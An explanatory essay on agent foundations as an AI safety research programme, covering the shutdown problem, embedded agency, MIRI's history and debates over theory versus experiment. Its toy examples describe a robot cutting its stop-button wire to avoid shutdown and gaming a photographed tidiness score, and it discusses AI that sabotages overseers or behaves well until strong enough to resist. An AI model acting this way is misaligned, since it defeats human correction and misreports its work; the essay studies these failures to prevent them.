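# Agent foundations as a route to AI safety: reasoning about what any capable mind would do

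## What agent foundations is and the terms it uses

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of agents in general, done for the sake of AI safety. An agent is, roughly, a system that acts as if it wants the world to be a certain way and can bring that about in a range of circumstances. Most AI safety research starts with a particular neural network that a company has trained, and researchers test it, probe its internals or retrain it. Researchers in agent foundations instead ask what must be true of anything that can reach goals across many different environments, and they hope the answer will cover AI systems that nobody has built yet.

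Both kinds of researcher care whether an AI system will let people correct it. Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot, and there is a stop button on the wall. An experimenter would run the robot through several hundred shifts, press the button at odd moments, and count how often the robot stops, stalls, or gets in the way of the person reaching for the button. She might then change the training and count again. She would learn a good deal about how this network behaves in situations like the ones she tried.

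A theorist would write down a toy problem instead. Suppose the robot scores 10 for finishing the shift's work and 0 for stopping early. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone presses the button, and cutting the button's wire takes time, which lowers the robot's score by 1. If it leaves the wire alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it cuts the wire, its score is 10 − 1 = 9. It therefore cuts the wire, although nobody gave it any wish to survive.

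The obvious fix, rewarding the robot for stopping, works badly. If the reward is 12, the robot presses the button itself at the start of the shift. If the reward is exactly 10, the robot has no reason to press the button or prevent a press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. It will drive over the button's wire to save a second if the wire lies across its shortest route. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use the term "shutdown problem" for the problem of finding preferences under which an agent stops when someone presses the button, yet has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. They give it as an example of the small open problems from which they hope to learn something more general.

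The arithmetic doesn't depend on the robot's hardware or on whether it runs a neural network. It would also work for a person or a firm that always picks the option with the highest expected value. The experimenter doesn't need to assume this condition, but she learns only about her robot. The theorist's conclusion covers all and only the systems that meet the condition, so for each result in the field one has to ask which conditions it needs and whether humans and AI systems meet them.

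### The basic terms

Definitions of "agent" are still loose. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes agents as "minds that try to make stuff that they want happen". In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair, then an independent researcher, is a little more specific. He describes an agent as something that does something like maximising a utility function, carries a rough model of the world, and has some sort of boundary through which inputs come in and outputs go out. He then lists "what exactly do we mean by that?" among his research problems. People in the field disagree about which real systems count as agents. Here, "capable" means able to reach many different goals in many different environments, though the exact definition varies by theorem.

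A policy is the rule that takes everything an agent has observed so far and gives its next action. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the heating on when the temperature is below 19 degrees. Two systems can have the same policy but work differently inside. For example, a robot that looks up each move in a table would behave identically to one that plans each move, if the table listed the planner's move for every situation. A theorem about behaviour is therefore a theorem about policies, and applying it to an agent's internal workings requires a further argument.

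A utility function attaches a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The 7 and the 9 in the warehouse were expected utilities. An expected-utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest one.

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how the probabilities should change with experience. In the plain description that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give, a reasoner starts with a large collection of possible environments and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. Usually the evidence only makes an environment less likely, and then the ruling out is a matter of degree. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that its supervisor is strict, and presses the button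 on half of all shifts, or lax, and presses it on a tenth. That is where the 30 per cent came from (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). Now the supervisor presses the button on the first shift. The probability that she is strict becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83,

and the chance of a press on the next shift rises to about 43 per cent. Under the original payoffs, leaving the wire alone is now worth only 5.7, so one press has given the robot a stronger reason to cut it.

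A world model is information inside an agent that could be used to work out the likely effects of the agent's actions. The robot's beliefs about supervisors, buttons and wires are a small world model. A world model doesn't have to look like a map or a picture, and it may be hard to find in a real neural network even if it is there.

An idealisation is an assumption that researchers make to prove a theorem, even though they know it is false of real agents. The most common is that an agent has unlimited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein defend the practice with an example from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal way to play, which is to lay out the tree of every possible continuation and work backwards from the final positions. No machine can build the whole tree, but the ideas of trees and backtracking let programmers see why a practical shortcut should work.

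The idealised agent that comes up most often in this field is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward, and it considers every computer program that could have produced all its observations and rewards so far. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining steps. No computer can run AIXI, but under some assumptions one can prove that it does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate.

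Substrate independence means that a fact about something holds no matter what the thing is physically made of. Facts about computation are like this. For example, a proof that a sorting procedure needs at most a certain number of comparisons applies to both a silicon chip and a clerk sorting index cards. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, considers agency substrate-independent in the same way, so he expects to learn about it from theorems and sees little use in experiments on existing models.

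### Agents that are part of their own world

The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that began working on aligning AI with human interests in about 2003. MIRI dates its focus on agent foundations to 2013, and the Soares and Fallenstein paper set out the programme a year later. The programme has six topics: how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about logical facts it has not yet worked out, how it can trust a successor smarter than itself, how to build it so that it tolerates correction, and how it can learn what to value. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they could start on at once, that few others were studying, that would help with building safe systems in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI system.

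In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, released the first version of *Embedded Agency*, which gathers most of these topics around a single difficulty and illustrates it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees and affects the game only through the screen and controller, he can hold every possible version of it in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is an agent of this kind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about herself and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of material as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant think they understand how Alexei works, but that nobody yet understands how Emmy does. They divide her difficulties into four problems, which they warn are closely connected.

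Decision theory is the problem of what it means for Emmy to choose. Alexei can compare the results of pressing different buttons, but Emmy's choice is part of her world, and if she knows herself well enough, she may already know what it will be. If she is certain she won't take an action, that action has probability zero, and the usual formula for its expected utility, which conditions on her taking it, divides zero by zero.

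Agents that reason by logical proof can fail in an odder way, by choosing the worse of two options because of a valid proof. Suppose such an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the five. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is true because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, whenever one can prove "if P is provable, then P", one can also prove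 P. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they rigged the example slightly by making the ten the default. Acting on whichever proof turns up first is hardly better, because the agent's choice then depends on the order in which it searches.

Their next problem, embedded world-models, arises because Emmy is smaller than her world. Bayesian updating assumes that the true environment is among the reasoner's hypotheses. Emmy cannot store even one complete description of her world, so this assumption fails, and several of the theorems that guarantee good learning no longer apply. She also can't work out everything that her beliefs imply. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a complicated contraption that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. A reasoner could know exactly which contraption is in the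 box and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for that kind of ignorance, which the field calls logical uncertainty. Emmy's goal may also rest on a mistaken picture of the world. The Alignment Forum's example is an agent built to maximise the number of diamond atoms as classical physics describes them. If it learns quantum mechanics, it may find that its goal no longer refers to anything.

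Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or turns itself into one. The builder has all the power until the successor exists, and may then have none. It cannot check the successor's every move in advance, because if it could predict those moves, the successor would be no smarter than it is. The builder would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that the successor reasons the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. Logicians showed in the 1930s that a formal system that argues this way about itself becomes inconsistent. The warehouse button is also a problem of robust delegation, with people as the builders.

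Subsystem alignment is the same worry applied to an agent's own parts. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself to make money, and that part may propose plans that make a lot of money but wreck the world. A misaligned part can also arise by accident, when a search over a rich enough space of possible solutions finds one that is itself searching for something else.

A result about an agent like Alexei needs a further argument before it applies to an agent like Emmy, and humans are clearly like Emmy. AI systems vary more. A chatbot that only exchanges text with a user has fairly clean inputs and outputs, while a system that can edit files on the machine it runs on does not. For years researchers mostly asserted that AIXI fails as a model of embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*,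 working mainly with a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

Later writers widened the field. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, recast it as a search for definitions that still hold when a powerful system optimises hard against them. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) lists optimisation, goals, world models, abstraction, counterfactuals and embeddedness among the concepts that need such definitions. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue between researchers from late 2023, explicitly uses the name for more than MIRI's older work in logic and decision theory.

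### From one institute to several small groups

MIRI itself has left the field. MIRI (2024) reports that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and now believes that alignment research, both its own and other people's, has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It now tries to persuade governments and the public to halt frontier AI development. It parted with its Agent Foundations team at the end of June 2024, explaining that the team's two sponsors, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results in time. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and planned to continue his research, mainly by studying when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its safety-relevant properties. That same year, the American sister project of ALTER, an Israeli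 nonprofit, was hiring researchers for learning-theoretic AI safety, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's programme, which looks for provable guarantees about agents that learn.

Small groups of a few people each now carry on the work. Kosoy published papers in April, July and September 2026, all titled "Stringological sequence prediction", according to the field's index on LessWrong, another discussion site. Altair and Alfred Harwood run Dovetail, which won a grant from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and in 2025 advertised for a team of roughly four to six mathematicians to work under them. Iliad announced a conference for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, the third in a series on agent foundations, with about 35 places. The newest group, AIXI Labs, is a London nonprofit dating from July 2026, with a core team of Cole Wyeth, Hutter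 and Aram Ebtekar. They plan to work out risks and safeguards on variants of AIXI and then test them on agents built from language models, which is closer to experimental work than Altair wants to be. Wyeth has also come to think that superintelligence may arrive quite soon, and is moving away from what the announcement calls "curiosity-driven agent foundations". One reader of the announcement objected that AIXI maximises whatever reward it receives, whereas developers use reward as a signal for the behaviour they want. A theory that leaves this out, the reader argued, may describe a problem that real AI systems do not face.

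## The case for studying capable minds in general

The case for agent foundations rests on four claims.

1. The AI systems that could cause a catastrophe do not exist yet, or they differ in important ways from the systems that researchers can test.
2. Capable agents share important properties whatever their design.
3. Researchers can discover those properties largely by reasoning.
4. Knowing the properties would help people make AI safe.

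Someone who accepts all four claims has a reason to study capable agents in general before dangerous ones exist, but that doesn't mean everyone in AI safety should do so. In *Agent foundations*, Altair welcomes experiments on existing models for answering other questions, such as how those models work inside. One could also accept only some of the claims, for example by believing that capable agents have a lot in common but that the only way to find out what they share is to build some and watch them.

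### Whether today's systems are evidence about later ones

A December 2023 essay, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that dangerous systems will differ from testable ones. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as general as a human's.) Its author thinks people use the word "AI" for two different things. Those who fear a catastrophe mean systems that model the world and act on it as humans do, but with inhuman processing power and values, while experimenters study whatever current training methods produce. In the author's view, anyone who assumes these are the same kind of system is making a strong claim about how intelligence works and ought to prove it. Nobody would study the hand-written opponents in video games from around 2000 to learn how a language model works, although people call both of them AI.

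Humans and some groups of humans are the only known examples of the kind of system that people worry about. They plot in private and deceive one another, and the cleverer ones tend to be better at it. In 2023 many experimenters argued that language models showed no sign of hidden plotting and that training would never produce it. The essay accepts this but draws a different conclusion. If language models can't plot, they were never the systems that people feared, and they will never have a human's general abilities, because the same missing ability keeps them both safe and limited. The essay warns that someone could remove the limit with a small design change and go on believing that language models are safe, without noticing that the reasons for believing it no longer hold.

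One reader replied that researchers could learn a lot from careful experiments on current models, such as deliberately training a fault into a model to study it. The same reader saw about a 15 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate research while still doing all its serious planning in readable text. Such an AI would be very powerful but unable to plot in secret, and what people learn from language models would carry over to it. The author conceded that the title was overstated and argued more narrowly that the processes inside current models may lack something central to general intelligence, so it would be rash to assume that later systems will have the same limits.

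The narrower claim is easier to accept, but current models can provide better evidence of danger than of safety. If a model sabotages its overseers, that shows ordinary training can produce a saboteur. If it never does, that is only weak evidence about a more capable successor, which may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't.

The essay also predicted that language models would never do anything very interesting, such as make great scientific discoveries on their own, even if developers scaled them up a thousandfold with the same training setup. This prediction can now be checked against recent results. METR (November 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models now complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours,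 compared with about an hour in March 2025. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes an AI proof, released by OpenAI, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to a puzzle. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

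These results are a problem for the essay under either of two explanations. Developers may have changed the training setup so much that the prediction no longer applies. By the essay's own reasoning, they would then have removed the limit that kept the models safe, and experiments on the new models would be direct evidence about dangerous models. Or the models may have become this capable without learning to plot, in which case ability and danger don't have the same source.

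In August 2025 Altair gave a similar reason for ignoring existing models, saying that they do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand. That claim is harder to defend now, because a system that works through a day's programming and changes its approach when the first attempt fails is an agent in the rough sense, at least within software. METR's figures are better evidence of what these systems can do than of what goals they have. Completing a long task on request doesn't show whether a system has any goal that persists from one task to the next, and many of the field's arguments are about such goals.

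Defenders can still argue that later systems will be different. In the comments on a June 2026 post, *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, one reader pointed out that AI systems may invent new ways of building AI, so a future superintelligence need not resemble anything people are building today. Another replied that the outcome probably depends on the path taken, which would make today's systems a useful clue. A third observed that no test of behaviour can rule out a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. This holds however capable the tested systems become. By late 2026, software agents are no longer too weak to count as evidence, but their good behaviour still can't show that a much more capable system would behave well.

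### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. Fitness has no such formula because it depends on nearly everything about an animal and its surroundings, although biology would make little sense without the concept. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". Researchers don't agree on what the resulting dispute is about, which is why a wiki page on it is titled *Something like realism about rationality*.

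Someone who thinks intelligence is like momentum will expect a simple and powerful theory of it, and perhaps an ideal method of making decisions that every capable agent approaches. Ngo doubted this because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks looks messy. A friend told Ngo that a mind with contradictory preferences would break down if someone made it much more intelligent. Ngo thought that a much smarter mind might still be a patchwork, as human minds are, and that there might be no single correct way to make a person that much smarter. Ngo acknowledged that human intelligence copes with many problems it didn't evolve to solve, so something general may be at work in it. But animals also thrive in habitats they didn't evolve in, and that hasn't made fitness any easier to define.

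Demski disliked the framing but accepted the comparison of rationality with fitness. He replied that fitness is messy, but there is still a theory of evolution, and it explains why so many different animals have so much in common. Biologists before Darwin would have been right to want such a theory, and Demski wants one for agents. A sceptic in the same discussion answered that people can build complicated things only on ideas that give extremely precise predictions. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore the underlying machine code because the result is virtually always the sum. Ideas that are only roughly right don't allow this, because the errors accumulate. The sceptic added that a researcher who wants to know what an antidepressant does should give it to an animal instead of studying what makes animals fit.

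Demski answered that biologists have built on the concept of fitness, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He also argued that a safety argument doesn't have to predict a system's behaviour precisely. In computer security, people become confident in a system when the argument for it depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely, and they don't need an exact model of every attacker.

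If Demski is right, capable agents can share important properties even though nobody can write an equation for intelligence. This is a weaker claim than the one many people associate with the field. With a theory like fitness, biologists know what sort of thing to look for in an animal, but they still have to examine it. Critics add that agents in the older work were usually pictured as a short decision procedure attached to a separate model of the world, whereas a large language model mixes the two in one network. The theorems on preferences, world models and power-seeking are attempts to show that capable agents have some properties in common anyway.

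Ngo has since changed his mind. In a comment under *Agent foundations*, he writes that he now endorses something very close to what he used to call rationality realism, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He doesn't give his reasons there, so the comment alone isn't much of an argument against the doubts he raised in 2018.

### Why Altair sees no use for experiments

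Altair expects agency to resemble computation, a concept mathematicians managed to define exactly. Computability theory studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve at all. In the 1930s Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, while other mathematicians worked with the lambda calculus, a set of rules for rewriting formulas. The two can solve exactly the same problems, which is a good sign that both captured the right concept. The mathematicians did this work without a physical computer. Altair points out that people also invented the first fully general programming languages before they built fully general computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers.

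Most scientists observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks that researchers in agent foundations already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, and want to work out their consequences, such as what fraction of AI systems will seek resources regardless of their final goals. Chemists couldn't have worked out chemistry by reasoning alone, because matter could have obeyed many different laws. With agents, Altair believes that a few decades of living among people and many conversations with other researchers already provide enough facts, but he doesn't yet understand those facts. He therefore finds it misplaced when people ask which experiments he plans to run.

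Altair concedes that the right experience matters. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered computability theory, because although Archimedes had human calculators in front of him, nothing in his life suggested the idea of a computing machine. Altair thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have discovered it if they had thought the world depended on it. He also wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Readers pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement of logic, and Altair accepted that he might have been wrong. The correction doesn't affect his claim that Turing needed no experiments, but it removes his best example of someone who set out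 to build a theory for engineers and succeeded by thought alone.

The comparison also leaves open what "computation" means. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a post from June 2026, defines it at four levels, from top to bottom: what a Turing machine can do with unlimited time; the complexity classes, which sort problems by how much time or memory they need; what is practical in this universe; and what real chips and neurons do. Pure reasoning is enough for the top level. The post treats the usual rule about which problems are practical as a fact about our universe that might not hold in others. It then raises the question of which level a theory of agency would belong to. AIXI, with its unlimited computing power, belongs at the top. Embedded agents have limited time and memory, so their problems begin at lower levels, where a theorist needs to know more about the world.

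### The long objection and the replies to it

An anonymous commenter who doesn't work in AI safety wrote the most popular reply to *Agent foundations*. The commenter thinks Altair has misunderstood what experiments are for. In the commenter's view, for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a vast number of similar-looking models don't, and only testing them against the real system can tell them apart. People overlook this because they remember the theories that survived, such as general relativity, which Einstein was so sure of that he said he would feel sorry for God if the measurements disagreed. Far more elegant theories came to nothing, and people don't tell stories about those. The commenter also asks why physics should be the example to follow. A sociologist who studies happiness, or an investor who wants to know which start-ups will succeed, gets further by trying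 things than by writing equations, and intelligence may be more like those subjects.

The commenter then points out that theories of agency can already be tested on humans, who are generally intelligent and at least sometimes behave like agents, and on current AI models, which are cheap to test repeatedly. If a theory doesn't help us understand either, the commenter asks why anyone should trust it about the first very powerful AI. The commenter notes that Nate Soares expects the first such minds to be a mess of badly connected parts, with no clearly separate goal inside them. A theory that holds only for tidy agents might therefore fail to cover the systems people need it for. Altair does lack data on at least one important question, namely how well the systems people want to align can be described as agents. The commenter thinks humans fit that description well in some respects and badly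 in others.

Finally, the commenter doubts that computation is a fair comparison. Computation may be one of the few intuitive ideas that turned out to have a clean mathematical definition. Consciousness still has none, and assuming that agency will behave like computation begs the question. Even in computer science, a proof that an algorithm runs in a reasonable number of steps is no help if the constants are so large that nobody can run it.

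Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of ideas that began in thought: Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's notion of velocity at an instant, Leo Szilard's resolution of Maxwell's demon, information theory, formal logic, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. She grants that people forget failed ideas, but says they forget most experiments too. She adds that counting failures ignores the value of the successes, and she thinks such concepts account for a very large share of scientific progress.

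The anonymous critic replied that these ideas became reliable only because scientists later tested, repaired, and sometimes discarded them. The critic seems to be right about this. Schrödinger's guess was brilliant, but we know it was roughly correct because others later worked out the structure of DNA. The list is good evidence that people can find the right concept by thinking, but much weaker evidence that they can tell by thinking alone that they have found it.

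Altair then said that the critic had read too much into the word "experiments". He meant that he currently has no use for training neural networks. When he formulates a conjecture, he constantly worries about whether its assumptions match reality, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it. After more than three years of work he doesn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years. This is a reasonable account of early research, but he could spend those years on the wrong concept and have few ways of finding out.

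Other researchers have found ways to check the theory. Nate Showell, another commenter, compared the field to string theory and asked for a single testable prediction about current systems. Cole Wyeth offered one, having predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at forecasting sequences drawn from AIXI's weighting of programs. Apparently they do. Wyeth calls the link very loose, and a good score doesn't show that the model reasons like AIXI, but the theory did at least lead to an experiment that could have gone the other way. Mateusz Bagiński suspected that agents might turn out to be like the complex systems in which one can prove a few neat things but has to simulate or observe the rest. In such systems, surprising measurements often come before the theory that explains them. Biologists noticed that an animal's metabolism grows with its mass in a regular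 way, and theorists only later derived the pattern from how bodies distribute resources.

### The comparison with continental philosophy

In June 2026 a researcher who signs as IanWS published *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*. He had studied French thought at college, and agent foundations felt uncannily familiar when he turned to it. He mainly compares it to the work of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who built on Freud's ideas and expressed the results in symbols and equations. In his view, Lacan's notation looks rigorous and is enjoyable to work out, but the theory builds ideas on top of other ideas and can predict little.

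IanWS's clearest example comes from Andrew Critch's series of posts on boundaries. Critch starts with an employee who may or may not keep a good boundary between work and private life. Later in the series, he defines a boundary with a modified Markov blanket, which is roughly a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from its outside. IanWS likes the original idea but worries that the definition is more precise than such a rough idea justifies. He wants theorists to state their assumptions as axioms, so that others can see which ones a conclusion depends on. He doesn't ask for experiments in every case.

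Several readers thought the comparison unfair. One listed researchers, including Kosoy, whose work doesn't fit the description. Another complained that IanWS calls the field both too vague and too fond of formal rigour, though both can be true if a precise definition rests on a vague idea, as IanWS thinks happened with boundaries. One defender argued that nobody knows whether most experimental safety work is relevant to superintelligence either, and that it is better to fail at a problem that matters than to study thoroughly whatever is easiest to study.

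A reader who had given a talk on the field at a university in Tokyo raised a more damaging question. Since 2014 researchers have been developing mathematics that is supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 machines have been able to at least imitate agents. The reader asked why hardly anyone had checked whether Claude forms the concepts that the theory predicts, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs as one of the field's formalisms describes. A few papers had put decision puzzles to language models, the reader said, but nobody needs a mathematical theory of agency for that. A serious attempt would be informative even if it failed, because it might show why the mathematics doesn't fit. If a theory holds for every capable agent, it should be possible to apply it to the ones that exist now, and the field's defenders have no good excuse for not trying.

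### True names

Even if researchers learn what capable agents have in common, they still have to show that this knowledge would make AI safer. Wentworth's answer in *Why Agent Foundations?* starts from Goodhart's law. When people push hard on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something they value, it stops being a good stand-in. He tells the story of a Soviet factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, then lumps of steel when they switched to rewarding weight. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples of proxies, such as test scores for education and step counts for health.

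Suppose, for example, that the warehouse robot has ten hours to tidy the shelves, and a supervisor scores the result from a photograph. Each hour of sorting adds 1 point of real order and 1 point to the score. Each hour spent arranging a neat front row, with the mess pushed behind it, adds 3 points to the score and no real order. A robot that only knows how to sort will score 10 points and produce 10 points of real order, and anyone who compares the photograph with the shelves will find that they match. A more capable robot discovers the front-row trick and spends all ten hours on it, scoring 30 points but producing no real order.

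The supervisor's tests of the clumsy robot were sound, because the score was a good guide to everything that robot could do. The score failed only when a better search reached options where it no longer matched the order. This is why Wentworth distrusts methods that look fine today. If people train a powerful AI on what looks good to them, he expects it to find ways of looking good. Even with perfect labels, an AI may learn a goal that matches the labels only in the situations it trained on, much as humans invented condoms even though evolution selected them for having children.

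Wentworth thinks the solution is to find a "true name", his term for a mathematical definition that keeps working however hard someone optimises against it. In his example, a device leaks a radio signal, and an engineer might try to make the leak safe by ensuring that it has zero correlation with the secret signal inside. But correlation only picks up straight-line relationships. Suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks Y = X². The correlation is zero because the averages of X and of X × Y = X³ are both zero, but an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0.

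Mutual information, by contrast, measures any kind of dependence between two signals:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))], summed over all pairs of values x and y.

The mutual information is zero only if the signals are independent. In the example it is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits that the secret contains. If the engineer reduces it to zero, an eavesdropper can't learn anything about the secret from the leak, however clever they are. Wentworth hopes for equally robust definitions of concepts such as human values, goals and accepting correction. With such a definition of "goal", for instance, researchers could look inside a trained system and check whether it was pursuing something that nobody intended.

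One objection is that people often solve problems without a general theory. Markets kept factories from making useless nails long before economists had a good mathematical theory of markets, and people used unbreakable codes before anyone could prove them unbreakable. Wentworth agrees that someone might stumble on safe AI in the same way. But people also got markets and codes badly wrong many times, and it was rarely obvious which parts of a working system were essential. With a powerful AI, they might discover the mistake too late.

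Another objection is that even if a definition is perfect, every real device will fall slightly short of it, because manufacturing always has tolerances. A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* replied that the aim is to build systems that are on people's side and would use their own abilities to correct small errors, and that nobody plans to rely on containing a hostile AI flawlessly. That would help if the first such system is close enough to the target to want the errors corrected, and the theory would also have to establish how close that is.

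Wentworth's standard of success also differs from Altair's. For Wentworth, the test of a true name is showing "both empirically and mathematically" that systems which fit the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* quotes a 2025 survey that describes the path to safe AI in more practical terms: understand agents and optimisation, find out what is impossible and what any aligned system must have, and use this to design systems that remain safe when they reflect on themselves. Each step could take years, and in the exchange about fitness, Demski shared the sceptic's doubt that the theory would arrive in time to affect real systems. He works on it anyway because he is even more pessimistic about building safe AI without it.

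### What changes when AI can prove theorems

If time is the main constraint, AI that does mathematics could help a great deal. As late as March 2026, one reply in *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* said that models often wrote useful code and could occasionally finish a proof that was technical but conceptually simple. For anything new, it said, they were almost always useless, producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense. In April, however, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that mathematicians in other areas who had once dismissed the models were using them to discover and prove new results. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture followed in October, in a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. That month a theorist whom Ngo had mentored published *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which treats a person's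 present and future selves as players in a game, and acknowledged substantial AI assistance with the mathematics.

The Unique Games Conjecture was an exact statement that had lacked a proof since 2002. Agent foundations has few problems of that kind. A researcher can state the shutdown problem exactly for a toy robot and ask an AI to solve it, but no proof will show that the toy captures what people mean by an AI that accepts correction. Altair says he isn't yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones to study, and finding them is the part of the work that AI proofs speed up least. Mathematicians face the same difficulty. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that the real innovation in one of his papers was the language that made the main theorem possible, especially two of the definitions. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, told The Washington Post (2026)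 that mathematicians may come to emphasize choosing research directions and creating definitions more.

Proofs that are easy to produce can still help people choose definitions. A theorist can ask an AI for the consequences of a new definition of "goal" and for counterexamples, and may learn within a day that the definition counts a thermostat as having goals but excludes a person. Altair says that theorists discard most of the work they do before reaching a theorem. AI could help them discard much of it sooner.

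The same tools make the anonymous critic's worry more pressing, since anyone can now produce elegant theorems about the wrong thing with little effort. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe any real agent. Researchers will have to test that by comparing the definitions with humans and existing AI agents.

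## Which minds the word "any" covers

Whether it is true that any capable mind has some property depends on which minds "any" covers. There are at least four options: every possible mind, the minds that a process such as evolution or neural network training is likely to produce, the minds that pass some test of performance, and the minds with a certain internal structure.

It is easy to prove something about one class of minds and then apply it to another. Suppose someone proves that every system with a planner inside it will try to keep people away from its stop button, and concludes that every system that does well on long tasks will do the same. The conclusion needs the extra premise that only a system with a planner inside it can do well on long tasks. Wentworth and Altair have both tried to prove something like that premise, so far without success.

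### Every possible mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures a map of every mind that could exist, which he calls the design space of minds-in-general. All humans fit in a tiny dot on this map, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much from one another. AI systems could lie almost anywhere else, so Yudkowsky compares the term "AI" to a word for everything except ducks.

Yudkowsky distrusts anyone who says what all minds do, or what no mind does, because there are so many possible minds. Even counting only minds that could be described completely in a trillion bits, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion descriptions, and each is a chance for such a claim to be false. He suspects that people who make these claims have usually imagined themselves in the mind's place.

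The warning is sensible, but a strict law can still hold for a large class. Infinitely many programs sort a list by comparing two items at a time, and every one of them needs at least seven comparisons for some lists of five items. Five items can stand in 120 different orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 different sequences of results, which is too few to tell 120 orders apart. The law depends on the programs being limited to comparisons, so it doesn't apply to a program that sorts numbers by reading their digits. The class of all possible minds has hardly any such restriction for a proof to use. Declaring that anything without the property in question isn't really a mind would add one, but Yudkowsky points out that this is cheating.

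Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied the same idea to goals. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, because a search for good plans can serve that goal as well as any other. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long.

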